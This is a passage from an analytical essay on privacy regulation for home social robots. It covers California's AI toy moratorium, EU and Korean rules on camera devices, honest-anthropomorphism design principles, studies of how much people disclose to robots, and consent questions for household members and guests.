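In 2026 California went further and banned some products outright. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 867* (2026), which the governor signed on 10 September, builds on the definitions in the companion chatbot law. CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) explains that it forbids making or selling a toy containing a companion chatbot, or offering one to stores, until 1 January 2031. The California State Senate's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk* describes a four-year moratorium on such toys for children under 16. The bill was broader in June, when The Genius of Play's *AI Companion Chatbot Legislation Update* (2026), from the toy industry, gave the age limit as 18.

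The ban depends on both a feature and an intended user. It would outlaw a plush robot that acts as a companion to nine-year-olds, but not the same chatbot on a tablet, and probably not a robot pet sold to adults. Toymakers therefore have a reason to relabel their products as robots for the whole family. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) called the bill overly broad and argued that it would deny children potentially beneficial technology. That objection to a ban is fair, but it applies less to a rule that would let toys talk and restrict what their makers do with the recordings. The ban is also too narrow as a privacy measure, because it does not cover a toy that films a child's bedroom but does not hold a conversation.

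Other states are moving in the same direction. The Genius of Play reported that AI toy proposals were advancing in New York and a growing number of states had passed broader companion chatbot laws that year. California added restrictions in September, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

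Congress could undo some of this. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would regulate developers of the most advanced AI models and override some state laws (Novak, 2026, *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*). The consumer group Public Citizen objected that the draft did nothing about AI companions or young people's mental health. The Tech Oversight Project said the bill would trade away existing and future child safety laws.

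Those are opponents' readings of a draft that its sponsors had released for comment before formally introducing it, so they don't settle whether California's chatbot and toy laws would survive. Still, federal override threatens feature-based rules more than it threatens the other American laws that cover robots, because the rules on companion chatbots come from the states, while the FTC Act and COPPA are federal statutes. If Congress displaced the state rules without replacing them, companion robots would be left with the general law whose gaps the states were trying to fill.

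### Product classes in Europe

The Cyber Resilience Act subjects some "important" products to stricter checks than the rest. Annex III lists, among others:

- home assistants that respond to natural language
- home security products, such as cameras and baby monitors
- connected toys that speak, film or track location
- wearable health trackers

The makers of these products can vouch for their own compliance only if they follow recognized standards or certification schemes. Otherwise, an outside body has to check the product.

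The toy class comes close to a pure feature-based rule, since it treats a talking teddy bear and a robot dog the same way. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025), an internet-connected toy counts as socially interactive if it has built-in technology for two-way communication, such as a microphone, speaker or camera.

For most products, though, the class depends on "core functionality", or what the product is mainly for. Password managers are on the list, but the European Commission says a smartphone that contains one generally stays out of that class because managing passwords is not its main purpose. A social robot could stay out of the stricter classes for the same reason. ElliQ answers spoken questions and provides access to services, which is most of the definition of a home assistant, but its maker could argue that it is mainly a companion. NEO carries cameras,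 but 1X sells it to do housework. A wheeled robot advertised for checking on the house during vacations looks much more like a security camera. Two robots with identical sensors could face different checks because their makers promoted different uses.

The regulation limits this by stating that extra functions don't by themselves take a product out of its class, so a company can't free a home assistant from the stricter checks just by adding wheels. The core functionality test is also reasonable, because without it practically every phone and laptop would fall into several classes at once. A feature-based privacy rule would face the same difficulty, so its drafters would have to choose features uncommon or risky enough to justify the extra work.

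### Moving cameras in South Korea

South Korea has a rule for one such feature, the mobile camera. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Personal Information Protection Act* (2023), an English translation of the statute, defines a "mobile visual data processing device" as one that takes or transmits pictures and that people can wear, carry or mount on a movable object. The law firm Yulchon's *PIPC Publishes New Guideline* (2024) lists self-driving vehicles, robots, drones and body cameras as examples. The law regulates them together because people can't tell in advance where any of these cameras will be.

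Article 25-2 restricts filming people in public places for work purposes. The operator needs their consent or another legal ground, or must clearly indicate the filming and give people a chance to refuse. Even if nobody refuses, the filming must stay within reasonable limits and be unlikely to infringe people's rights unduly. The decree on how to give notice, reproduced in Prighter's *Indication of Photographing with Mobile Visual Data Processing Devices*, allows a light, a sound, a sign or an announcement that people can easily recognize. Drone operators can post a notice online if it's too difficult to inform people on the spot.

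A company whose delivery robot films pedestrians must follow these rules. But Article 25-2 largely doesn't apply to someone who buys a robot for her own living room, because she isn't filming for work and her home isn't a public place. Even the article's ban on filming in bathrooms and changing rooms, which binds everyone, covers only those used by many unspecified people. The maker still has general duties over any footage it receives, but the one rule written for moving cameras does not cover homes, where most social robots will operate.

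Korean lawmakers have noticed part of this gap. Jung (2026) reports in *New bills target stealth recording with AI glasses* that members of the ruling party proposed two bills in late November. One would require makers and importers of wearable cameras to build in a recording indicator that nobody can disable, and would ban products designed to defeat it, with fines of up to 30 million won (about $22,300). The other would require people who film with such devices to signal that they are recording. The lawmakers complained that existing data protection law doesn't cover private individuals and that no law governs how companies design these cameras.

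They are right on both points, but their bills cover only cameras that people wear. Under these bills, a dinner guest's glasses would need an indicator, but the host's robot would not. The existing definition in Korea's data protection law would cover both devices.

### Smart glasses and bystanders

The glasses that prompted these bills are also the best evidence that the problem of recording bystanders is not limited to robots. In October 2026, US senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey opened an inquiry into Meta's smart glasses. *Senators Launch Inquiry Into Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'* (Yildirim, 2026) describes reports of men using the glasses to secretly film women while harassing them. *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks* (Mangalam, 2026) gives 25 November as Meta's deadline to respond.

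The senators' letter also raises a problem familiar from the Roomba images. Cole (2026), in *Senators Demand Meta Answer for 'Pervert Glasses' Following 404 Media Investigation*, reports that data labelers in Kenya viewed uncensored footage from the glasses, some of it sexual. More than 70 people have sued Meta, claiming that it exposed their intimate images to such workers. The senators objected that most bystanders in the footage had never consented to its use for training AI. In an earlier letter, from March, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) asked how Meta would get consent to face recognition from everyone its glasses capture. A company whose robot uses face recognition to greet visitors by name would find it just as hard to get everyone's consent.

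The two products do record differently. According to Fortune (2026), Meta's glasses take a photo or video only after the wearer presses a button or gives a spoken command. A robot that navigates by camera needs to see whenever it moves. Glasses also go to clinics and workplaces, while a home robot sees fewer people but may watch them for years. Legislators could reasonably set different storage limits or forms of notice for each product, but these differences don't justify protecting bystanders from only one of the two.

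A law that requires a recording light should also require that the camera cannot work without it, because a requirement for a light alone is easy to get around. Meta's glasses have had a recording light since 2021, but Cole notes that people have been modifying them for years to disable it. The glasses already disabled the camera when someone covered the light, and in July 2026 Meta announced an update that would also shut off the camera if the glasses detected tampering with the light.

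### Honest design

A robot with a face may mislead people about what it can sense. The main work on this problem is *Averting Robot Eyes* (Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues, 2017), an essay by two roboticists, a legal scholar and a doctoral student in robotics. It divides the privacy problems of home robots into three types: data privacy, boundary management, and social relationships.

Grossman's *Block that metaphor* gives examples of the second and third types. People can't protect themselves from abilities they don't know about, such as a sensor that detects them through a wall, or eyes that keep watching while the robot seems to look elsewhere. A designer can also use a robot's expressions to get people to disclose more.

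Kaminski and colleagues propose five design principles. Three are long-standing ideas in data protection: collect as little data as possible, specify the purpose of collecting it, and use it only for that purpose. A fourth, "dynamic feedback and participation", is about keeping people informed and involved while the robot is in use.

The fifth principle, "honest anthropomorphism", is that a robot's human-like features should not mislead people about what it senses. If a robot closes its eyes, for example, it should stop recording. A woman who sees its eyelids close while she undresses will naturally assume that it can't see her, even if the camera is in its chest.

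Engineers can make such a signal accurate in several ways. A shutter that closes with the eyelids physically blocks the lens, so nobody has to trust the software. A robot can switch to a distance sensor that detects a person in its path without capturing their face. Software can blur people before it stores or transmits an image. Each method limits what the robot can do. For example, it can't fetch a pill bottle it can't see. Blurring also protects people less than a shutter does, because the robot has to capture the image before altering it and may fail to blur some of what it should.

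A legal duty of honest anthropomorphism would suit the feature-based approach well, because it could apply to any product whose face or movements suggest whether it is sensing, including a doll or a speaker with animated eyes. An inspector could test compliance by closing the robot's eyes and checking whether the camera still sends data.

The drafters would still have to work out some details. Many robots blink for charm, so the rule should apply only when the eyes stay closed, to keep the camera from cutting out at every blink. Sound is harder to regulate because a sleeping face suggests that a robot can't hear, but the owner can't wake it by voice if the microphone is off. One compromise would let the microphone listen for the wake word, provided the robot stores and transmits nothing until it hears that word.

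A robot's body can also help ease privacy concerns. In *Privacy Communication Patterns for Domestic Robots*, Windl, Leusmann and colleagues studied how domestic robots could use their own abilities to do this. A robot can turn to face the wall or leave the room, and a guest will understand either gesture without instructions, whereas a smart speaker can do little more than change the color of a light.

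Grossman describes a conference discussion of later work on *dishonest* anthropomorphism, in which a participant suggested focusing on abuse because laws against unfair and deceptive practices already exist. The FTC could probably treat false eyelids as deception, but it would first have to discover the hidden camera, and by then the robot would have filmed its owner. A design rule could prevent that filming because it would apply before any robots were sold.

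### Harms from the combination

The main objection to feature-based rules is that a product can comply with each of them and still cause harm through the way its features combine. Grossman writes that movement and processing together turn a device that listens or films into "a roving spy". Suppose three separate rules require a companion robot to show a light when it films, disclose that it is an AI and announce that it reads emotions. A robot that follows all three can still combine a map of the home with the times its owner gets up at night, the tone of her voice and her missed pills to infer that she is developing dementia, an inference none of the rules covers.

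Coggins's worry about unwanted company is similar. Neither a rule on moving cameras nor a rule on chatbots will stop a robot from following someone to continue a conversation.

One reply is that a rule can name more than one feature. California's toy ban already applies only to toys that include a companion chatbot, and a rule against pursuing people who have ended a conversation could work the same way. A legislature could also regulate data linkage, for example by requiring separate consent before a company combines health records with recordings from the home. That rule would cover both the dementia example and a company that assembled the same profile from a speaker, a watch and a doorbell.

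This reply works for harms that legislators can foresee. The six features that Bell and colleagues identified can form 57 different combinations of two or more. Most of these are harmless and wouldn't need a rule, but it's hard to know in advance which ones would. A rule that listed enough features together would also come close to defining a social robot, and would lose the advantage of covering other products.

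A better reply is to require an assessment of the whole product. The Cyber Resilience Act already requires makers to assess a product's security as a whole, including the components they build in. A privacy law could require a similar assessment before sale for any product with two or more listed features, such as a moving camera and a continuing conversation. The assessment would cover what those features make possible together. This would matter most in the United States, which has no general counterpart to the GDPR's impact assessment. In Europe, it would add a duty for makers who are not controllers.

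## Whether a moving, talking body changes what people reveal

A law that lists risky features has to list the right ones. Supporters of a separate legal category assume that people reveal more to a machine whose body moves and talks. If so, a robot may warrant stricter rules than a speaker with the same microphone. Otherwise, the case for separate rules for robots loses much of its factual support, though Coggins's point about unwanted company would still hold.

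Researchers have measured how worried people say they are about privacy, what they disclose, and what they do to protect themselves. These measures don't always match. Studies of websites and social media have often found people who express strong concern about privacy but share personal details freely, a pattern researchers call the privacy paradox. A survey of people's worries therefore can't show what they will tell a robot at home.

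### How worried people say they are

Windl and colleagues ran the clearest test of movement. In an online survey, 90 people read descriptions of 12 imaginary "smart assistants" for the home. The descriptions combined four levels of movement with three levels of what the researchers called interaction. An assistant could stay where its owner put it, follow a path the owner had set, roam one floor, or go anywhere in the house. It could perceive only what was in front of it, turn to look around, or turn and handle objects. After each description, participants rated on a 100-point slider how far they agreed that they were "strongly concerned" about their privacy.

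Worry rose with each step on both scales, and movement had the larger effect, with a partial eta squared of .226 against .059 for interaction. This means movement explained about 23% of the variation in ratings that remained after the analysis set aside the other factor and each person's general tendency to worry, which it could do because everyone rated all 12 assistants. By a common rule of thumb, .06 is a medium effect and .14 a large one. Movement may have had the larger effect simply because the gap between a fixed device and one that climbs stairs is wider than the gap between a device that watches and one that can open a drawer, so the figures don't show that movement is four times as worrying as handling objects.

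The analysis found no sign that the two factors interacted. As far as a sample of 90 can show, the ability to handle objects added about the same worry whether the assistant stayed on a shelf or moved around the house. This counts somewhat against the argument that robots' abilities are worse in combination than separately, at least for these two.

Participants' explanations were mostly about control. They could put a fixed assistant in a room where nothing private happened, and they could draw a path that avoided the bedroom. One person felt safer with an assistant that stayed on one floor, because they could get away from it by going upstairs or downstairs. Another wrote that with an assistant that could change floors, "there is no safe place in the house".

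None of the 12 descriptions mentioned conversation or a face, so the survey provides no evidence about talking robots. Participants also reacted only to a few sentences of text. Windl and colleagues left out pictures so that people wouldn't think of particular brands, but someone who imagines a roaming machine may feel differently after living with a real one for a month. And since the descriptions differed only in movement and interaction, participants could easily guess what was being tested.

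Another problem is that Windl and colleagues excluded 61 of the 151 people they recruited, or 40%. They removed 48 for low effort, such as explaining a rating in two to four words or pasting the same explanation 12 times, and nine for rating every assistant at the extreme end of the scale. The other four failed attention checks or similar tests. Paid online surveys need such filters, but some of the people removed may have answered sincerely. Someone who doesn't care about privacy at all would rate every assistant at zero and have little to add. Leaving such people out makes movement look more important than it is.

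Bell and colleagues found little worry about movement in their interviews, held in March and April 2024. This is compatible with the result from Windl and colleagues, who asked about privacy directly and varied movement from one description to the next, because the interviewers did not mention privacy until the last part of the interview. People seem to mind a roaming camera once somebody draws their attention to it, but it isn't the first thing they think of. About half of the interviewees did raise the collection of audio and video. Most had little or no concern about buying the robot for themselves, but most had at least one concern about a child using it. One woman said she had no concerns because the idea was so new that she "wouldn't even know where to begin".

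People worry more about companies than about robots entering their rooms. Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux (2021), in *Do Privacy Concerns About Social Robots Affect Use Intentions?*, surveyed 292 people in the United States about MIMO, an invented companion robot. Roughly half read about a version that complied with privacy law and stored data securely, and the rest about an invasive version that did neither. On a five-point scale, concern about institutions such as the manufacturer averaged 3.14 for the privacy-friendly robot and 4.22 for the invasive one. Concern about physical intrusion averaged 2.02 and 2.61, both lower than either average for institutions.

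The descriptions of MIMO dealt mainly with data, which probably steered people toward that worry. The survey also had no speaker or camera for comparison, so it can't show what a body adds. It does suggest that worry makes people less willing to use a robot. Willingness was about two-thirds of a point lower on a five-point scale among people who read about the invasive robot. Encouragement from friends and family predicted willingness more strongly than privacy did, however. An earlier survey by the same two researchers, about social robots in general, found no significant link between concern and willingness. People may take privacy into account only when considering a specific product. Both surveys measured intentions, and real buyers rarely get such a clear summary of a robot's faults.

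The purpose of a device seems to matter as well. The Future of Privacy Forum's *AgeTech Sector Report* (2026) found that users accepted a single-purpose pill dispenser far more readily than an AI companion with a camera. The products differ in purpose, sensors and social behavior, so the comparison can't show which difference put people off. *Evaluating Peoples Perception of Trust and Privacy based on Robots Appearance* asked people how much they trusted a robot that requested to see their identity documents and take their picture. It found that context played a big part in how they understood the robot's role and how sensitive they considered the information.

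### What people disclose

Bell and colleagues expect people to disclose more to a humanlike machine, while Calo's worry about feeling watched implies that they would be more guarded. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* describes an older experiment on conversations about health habits. The experiment's designers expected people to treat a physical robot as more humanlike than an on-screen agent but, in line with Calo's argument, to tell it less about themselves.

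The best direct comparison supports neither prediction. *Tell me more! Assessing interactions with social robots from speech* (Laban, George and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments at the University of Glasgow with 26, 27 and 61 people. Each person sat in a soundproof room and answered questions, in random order, from a small humanoid robot that gestures as it speaks (NAO), a Google Nest Mini speaker and a human researcher. All three asked scripted questions about topics such as work, money, relationships and health. Participants believed the two machines were working by themselves, but a researcher outside the room triggered their lines.

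| Experiment | People | Words to the robot | Words to the speaker | Words to the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 | 97 | 90 | 132 |
| Second | 27 | 46 | 47 | 89 |
| Third | 61 | 86 | 85 | 127 |

The numbers are average words per answer. People said more to the human than to either machine, and the difference was statistically significant in the second and third experiments. There was no significant difference in any experiment between how much they said to the robot and to the speaker, even though people in all three rated the robot as better able to sense and feel.

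The third and largest experiment found no clear difference between the robot and the speaker in how much people said, but the estimate was imprecise. The 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well) ran from about 24 more words for the robot to about 22 more for the speaker, and the average answer to either machine was about 85 words long. The experiment therefore rules out the possibility that a robot's body doubles how much people say, but it could still increase it by a quarter.

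In the second experiment, people believed they had disclosed considerably more to the robot than to the speaker, with averages of 3.9 and 3.0 on a seven-point scale, though they spoke almost the same number of words to each. A study that only asked people how much they had revealed would have found an effect of the body. Word count is also an imperfect measure, because a short statement such as "I lost my job" can reveal more than two minutes of talk about hobbies.

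Chiang, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics*, analysed the content of the same recordings, using software to group the answers by theme, such as family relationships or money. They found no significant difference between listeners in how often each theme came up. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the original researchers had chosen the questions and assigned topics to the listeners at random, and a person who is asked about money will mostly talk about money. A more informative test would look at what people bring up unprompted.

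In Glasgow, people told the human more than they told the robot, which is some evidence against Hartzog's worry that people may confide more in a secretly operated robot than in a human. But the questions were fairly ordinary, and the human sat facing them and was openly interested. People with something embarrassing to hide may behave differently. *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?* (Stock, Schlögl and Groth, 2023) cites several studies in which people disclosed more to a chatbot than to a person.

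The strongest evidence that a body increases disclosure comes from a study of a robot that used a language model. In *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*, Kian, Zong and colleagues (2025) had 26 university students do daily exercises at home for two weeks, guided by a version of GPT-3.5. The exercises came from cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts. Fourteen students worked with Blossom, a small crochet-covered robot that moved its head while speaking and seemed to breathe while waiting. The other 12 used a chatbot.

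Trained raters then marked each of the students' answers as high or low in intimacy. With the robot, the share of answers that revealed a lot about opinions, judgments or emotions rose from 27% on the first day to 42% on the last, while with the chatbot it fell from 20% to 12%. The difference between these trends was statistically significant. For facts about the students' lives, the robot group's average share was also higher, at 29% against 21% for the chatbot group, but neither this difference nor any change over time was significant.

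Psychological privacy protects feelings, so the result supports those who think robots threaten more than data. But Kian and colleagues describe a spoken voice only for the robot. The students may have responded to being spoken to, in which case a talking speaker would have worked as well. The researchers also helped set up the robots in the students' homes, which may have made that group feel more involved. And the exercises prompted students to share their feelings, which a kitchen robot usually doesn't do. The study had too few students for the exact percentages to be very reliable, but the two groups clearly moved in different directions.

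Two other studies suggest that design details can affect what people disclose even when the type of device stays the same. Stock and colleagues gave chatbots different on-screen faces. A non-human face seemed to have little effect on disclosure, while a human face may have increased it, contrary to earlier research in which a human face made people disclose less. In *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), people worked on a physical task with a robot that did not look human and chatted with them as they worked. One version shared a lot about itself and the other shared little. Studies of more humanlike machines had found that such sharing can build trust, but here people disclosed more to the version that shared little. A rule that stopped robots from talking about themselves might therefore fail to protect privacy, or even harm it.

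Researchers have also studied whether robots can exploit trust. In a 2018 experiment cited by Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux, Aroyo and colleagues examined whether a robot could get people to disclose sensitive information, follow its recommendations or gamble. Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux warn that people who trust a robot too much may let it cross physical and social boundaries as well as informational ones. This would support separate rules for robots only if people trust them more than they would trust a smart speaker that makes the same requests.

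### What people do to protect themselves

People can also act to protect their privacy, for example by covering a lens or leaving the room. Caine, Šabanović and Carter's *Older Adults Engage in Privacy Enhancing Behaviors* reports a 2012 experiment that gave people something harmless to hide. The researchers asked 18 adults aged 69 to 88 to prepare a surprise party for a caregiver who might be watching them. The participants blew up a balloon, hung a banner, took a flower delivery and phoned a guest. Six did so in front of a camera on the wall, six near a robot that stayed still, and six near a robot that followed them around. Both robots were low, wheeled machines with a visible webcam on top, and neither held a conversation.

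Four of the six people with the wall camera took steps to protect the secret, compared with one of the six with each robot. Some people covered the camera, hid the flowers behind their backs or walked backwards, while others avoided mentioning the party on the phone. The researchers had expected people to be most guarded around the mobile robot because it so obviously followed them. One participant in the mobile-robot group said of the machine, "I paid no attention to it."

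If this result is reliable, it matters because a camera on a robot may catch people off guard more than the same camera on a wall. But the statistics are weak. Caine and colleagues combined the two robot groups and reported a p-value of .057, which they called significant although it misses the usual threshold of .05. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the devices had the same effect. Theirs counts only differences in the direction they found, which was the opposite of the one they had predicted. A test that counts both directions gives about .11 on the same data. If two people in the camera group had behaved differently, little difference would have remained.

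The wall camera was also near the ceiling and had a wider view, and some participants doubted that the robot could see what they were doing. Others assumed that the caregiver was already on the way over and not watching. The height of the lens or the story about the party may therefore explain the result, rather than the robot's body.

The same participants filled in a questionnaire about how comfortable they would be doing various things at home with the device present. Those who had met the wall camera or the stationary robot said they would be much less comfortable having sex with a partner. Those who had met the mobile robot hardly changed their answers. Caine and colleagues suggest that people may have thought they could tell the mobile robot to leave. In the survey by Windl and colleagues, by contrast, movement always increased worry. Movement may both worry and reassure people, since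 a robot that can follow someone into the bedroom can also leave when asked, unlike a camera fixed to the wall. If so, the reassurance depends largely on whether the robot obeys.

Windl and colleagues also ran three focus groups, in which 22 people came up with 86 ways for a robot to show that its camera, microphone or internet connection was off. In 33 of these, the robot physically prevented the sensing, for instance by detaching a sensor or shutting itself in a soundproof box. The other 53 only gave a signal, such as a light or crossed arms. Several participants preferred the physical methods because they didn't have to trust the company, and wanted locks that the robot could not undo itself.

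The researchers then had 1,720 people each rate one of these methods from a written description. Most methods scored about equally well, which gives legislators little reason to prescribe a particular signal. But the ratings show only what people think of a signal, so they can't establish whether someone cooking dinner would notice a small light.

### Whether familiarity wears the effect off

People may stop treating robots as company once the novelty wears off, which would help the case for relying on general law. Most participants in the Glasgow experiments had never interacted with a robot before (88.5% in the first, 81.5% in the second and 72.1% in the third). Their behavior in a half-hour session may be a poor guide to how an owner behaves in the second year.

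There is some evidence of fading, but it mostly concerns chatbots. Kian and colleagues cite research in which users lost interest in chatbots over time and the social processes that help form a relationship weakened after several conversations. The decline in their own chatbot group fits this pattern. *From Small Talk to Rapport* reports that people with more experience of working alongside robots were less receptive to the version that talked a lot about itself, which hints at similar fading with robots.

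The evidence suggests that people tell robots more over time, rather than less. Kian and colleagues found that disclosure grew over two weeks, and Chiang and colleagues summarize earlier studies in which people who met a robot repeatedly told it more and came to see it as more socially capable. It would therefore be unwise to write a law on the assumption that disclosure will decline on its own. But two weeks is too short to show that the increase lasts, because the robot is still new to people then, and companies are selling companion robots that people may keep for years.

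### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested whether people reveal more to a machine that both moves and talks than the separate effects of moving and talking would predict, and the argument for a separate category depends on that. Windl and colleagues varied movement but not conversation. The robots in the Glasgow and therapy studies talked but did not roam, and the robot that followed older adults around did not talk.

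A suitable experiment would put the same language model, with the same voice, memory and microphone, into four devices: a plain speaker on a shelf, a stationary robot with a face, a speaker on wheels, and a robot with both a face and wheels. Researchers would assign the devices to households at random and leave them there for several months. If adding both a face and wheels increased how much people revealed by more than the sum of their separate effects, the combination itself would matter. If people revealed about the same amount to all four devices, a rule on conversation would make more sense than a rule on robots.

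Researchers have already made such comparisons on a smaller scale. In *Embodiment, privacy and social robots*, Tonkin, Vitale and colleagues developed a new measure of privacy because they suspected that people may disclose more to a robot they treat as human. *Be More Transparent and Users Will Like You* (2018) compared face enrollment on a talking, gesturing humanoid with enrollment on a screen-based kiosk that had equivalent capabilities and followed the same steps, a match the therapy study lacked.

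The home experiment would need to be much larger than the existing ones. Precision improves with the square root of the sample size, so halving the margin of error in the third Glasgow experiment would take about 244 people instead of 61, even with the advantage of testing everyone with every device. The home experiment should also measure all three outcomes in the same people: their stated worry, the sensitive things they mention without being asked, and how often they cover a lens or shut a door.

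The main difficulty is that researchers would have to listen to people at home. People who know that a university is recording their kitchen will be careful about what they say, and recording them secretly would be indefensible. One solution is to have software on the device count mentions of subjects such as health, money and family conflict, then delete the audio. Another is to adapt the surprise party from Caine and colleagues by giving each participant a harmless secret and checking which device picks it up.

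## Whose consent counts when a robot moves through a home

Everyone in those experiments had agreed to take part. In a home, one person usually accepts the robot's terms, but the robot records whoever lives there or visits. Kaminski asks whether permission to be in a room is also permission to record in it. American law has no single answer, and it treats a company that wants the recording differently from the police.

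### Being in a room and recording in it

American courts disagree about whether people who knowingly speak to a private party can object to being secretly recorded. In 1998 the California Supreme Court let a woman sue a television producer over a recording of what she said after a car crash. The nurse who treated her was wearing the producer's microphone. The woman knew the nurse could hear and remember her words, but she hadn't agreed to a recording. A federal appeals court also sided with a man who practiced quack medicine at home, after reporters posed as patients and secretly recorded him. Another appeals court found no violation when people working for a television program did much the same at an eye clinic. Kaminski thinks the home may be the deciding factor, which would help people recorded by a household robot.

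In those cases, though, somebody had hidden the microphone or camera. A robot's camera is usually in plain view, and courts often hold that people who knew the risk of exposure can't complain about it afterwards. Kaminski gives the example of a couple who lost their case over a published photograph of them embracing at a fair. By that logic, the more widely people know that home robots record, the weaker their privacy claims become.

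Wiretap law is stricter. The federal statute lets someone record a conversation she takes part in, while California and roughly ten other states require everyone's consent to record a private conversation. If a robot records two guests talking while their host is out of the room, nobody in the conversation has agreed, so a deliberate recording would violate even the federal statute. A company whose robot starts recording by mistake has a better defense.

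The closest precedent on police access is *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), in which the Supreme Court held that an officer may walk up to a front door and knock, as any visitor might, but may not bring a drug-sniffing dog there without a warrant. Kaminski infers that an owner who lets a robot into a room but clearly doesn't permit it to record there may keep her constitutional protection against the recording. Most owners set no such limits, and their position is worse. When someone shares data with a company, consumer law requires the company to protect the data, but constitutional law has often treated the same sharing as a reason to let the police see the data without a warrant.

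### The people who live with the robot

Li and colleagues, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, asked households to work out their own limits for a home robot. In the summer of 2025, 36 people aged 3 to 67, from 15 households, came to a lab that resembled a living room and met Temi, a wheeled robot with a touchscreen. Participants knew that a researcher in the room controlled it, so they could ask to see an idea acted out. Each household marked on its own floor plan where a robot could go. They then discussed scenarios like the surprise party and suggested designs that might prevent the problem in each.

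Most participants liked the idea of personal profiles. Each person's profile would hold her data and preferences, and nobody else in the house could open it without permission. A robot with a private reminder might tell its user only that it had one, then send the details to her phone. Almost all the households wanted to keep the robot out of some rooms, either always or at certain hours. Participants preferred to keep data in the home or on a server the manufacturer couldn't access. Almost all the households also wanted physical controls such as lens covers, off buttons and removable storage.

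Some of these ideas conflict. A robot has to recognize people to keep their profiles separate, so a woman who wants privacy from her roommate must let it identify her by her face or voice. A microphone in the hallway can still pick up sound through a closed bedroom door. One man said that arranging his day around the robot's schedule would feel like being "held hostage" in his own home.

Members of the same household also disagreed. A mother suggested sending the robot to her children's rooms to check on them. Her 11-year-old daughter answered that she would tell it to turn off, and the mother began to wonder who should be able to turn it on and off. In another household, a woman worried that someone could leave the robot recording and watch later what a roommate had done all day. Profiles don't settle such disputes, because somebody, probably whoever set up the robot, still has to decide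 who gets one and what it permits. A fairer default for adults would let any of them stop the recording in a shared room and require all of them to agree before it starts again.

The study has limits. Sessions lasted two hours at most, and in 14 of the 15 households, at least one adult participant had a four-year degree. The researchers had also written the scenarios to raise privacy problems, so participants may have sounded more worried than they would be at home. Several participants doubted they would use the controls they had designed. One woman said she didn't want to be in charge of all that data and that the company could have it. Controls won't help the people who live with an owner like her unless those people can use them too.

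A case from Taiwan shows how one person can use a household's robot to record another without consent. *Your robotic vacuum is a witness* (Fradella, Grispos and Joun, 2026) describes a husband who suspected his wife of an affair after he found a used toothbrush at their holiday home in September 2023. Three months later he opened the app of their robot vacuum to speak with her, and its live camera showed her with another man. He recorded the video and used it to win NT$500,000 (about $16,000) from the two of them for infringing his marital rights. The Taoyuan District Court then convicted him of recording private activity without consent, and on 18 August 2026 it sentenced him to five months in prison and fined him NT$150,000. According to *Man Wins $16,000 Proving Wife's Affair* (Alston, 2026), the court reasoned that proving the affair did not make the recording lawful and that marriage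 doesn't override a spouse's right to privacy.

Fradella and colleagues consider both rulings defensible, and they are probably right. The husband could lawfully keep the vacuum in the house and open its app, but neither gave him permission to record. That answers Kaminski's question fairly directly, at least for intimate moments. But the money he won gives other suspicious spouses a reason to take the same risk. Courts could remove that incentive by refusing such footage as evidence, but they would then also have to refuse footage of a caregiver hitting an old man, or write an exception for it.

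Convicting the husband required no separate law on robots. In Europe, too, national criminal law would often apply to him, even though the GDPR might not because of its household exemption. Germany's criminal code, for example, makes it a crime to violate a person's most intimate sphere by taking a picture of them in a home without permission.

### Guests

A dinner guest has usually not consented to the robot's data collection. The household exemption may also leave her without data protection rights against her host, depending partly on where the robot's camera points.

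The leading case is the Court of Justice's *Ryneš* judgment of 2014, which interpreted the same exemption in the GDPR's predecessor. František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, put a camera under the eaves of his house after attackers had repeatedly broken his windows. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. After another attack, the police used the footage to identify two suspects, one of whom complained that the filming was unlawful. The Court held that Ryneš could not rely on the exemption, because filming even part of a public space is not a "purely" personal or household activity. It added that his interest in protecting his family and property could still justify the recording.

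A robot that stays in the living room probably remains within the household exemption, even when it films a guest. If it follows its owner down the front path or watches the street through a window, the exemption may no longer apply. Ryneš could have checked once what his fixed camera covered, but the owner of a roaming robot could move in and out of the GDPR's scope several times a day without noticing.

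The exemption doesn't protect the maker. Recital 18 of the GDPR states that the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing. If the guest's image or voice reaches the maker's servers and the maker decides what to do with it, the maker needs a legal ground that covers her. Most of the usual grounds fit badly, because she has no contract with the company and hasn't seen a consent screen. The remaining ground, the company's legitimate interests, might cover a picture that the robot uses to avoid bumping into her and then deletes, but it is much weaker for keeping the picture to train software.

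Face recognition is even harder to justify. In 2020 guidelines, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, described a hotel that scans faces to spot its VIPs. The VIPs may all have agreed, but the system has to scan everyone else to find them, so the hotel needs everyone's explicit consent. A robot that recognizes family members' faces to greet them by name has the same problem. The "guest mode" that several of the Wisconsin households proposed would have it too if the robot had to analyze a visitor's face to recognize her as a visitor. Having the host turn on guest mode with a button before visitors arrive would avoid this.

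If a guest wants the maker to erase her data, the company may not know who she is, and Article 11 of the GDPR does not require it to identify her just to comply with the regulation. She may have to send it a photograph of herself so that it can find the recordings she wants deleted. If the robot keeps everything in its own memory, the maker may not be a controller, and she can only ask her host.

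About half of the households in the study by Li and colleagues wanted to restrict how guests used the robot. Much of their concern was about their own data, though some participants would have unplugged the robot or asked visitors first. One couple would explain what it could and couldn't do, then bring it out only if their guests wanted to see it. This protects guests more than the law requires. It works for a dinner party, but not for a plumber or a teenager's friends, and even dinner guests can find it awkward to refuse.

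### Distant operators and what buyers are told

An owner who lets a remote worker control her robot is also consenting on behalf of everyone the worker might see. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) define "you" as the individual who orders the humanoid NEO. By ordering, that person declares that she has read and consents to a separate privacy policy, but her husband and children make no such declaration.

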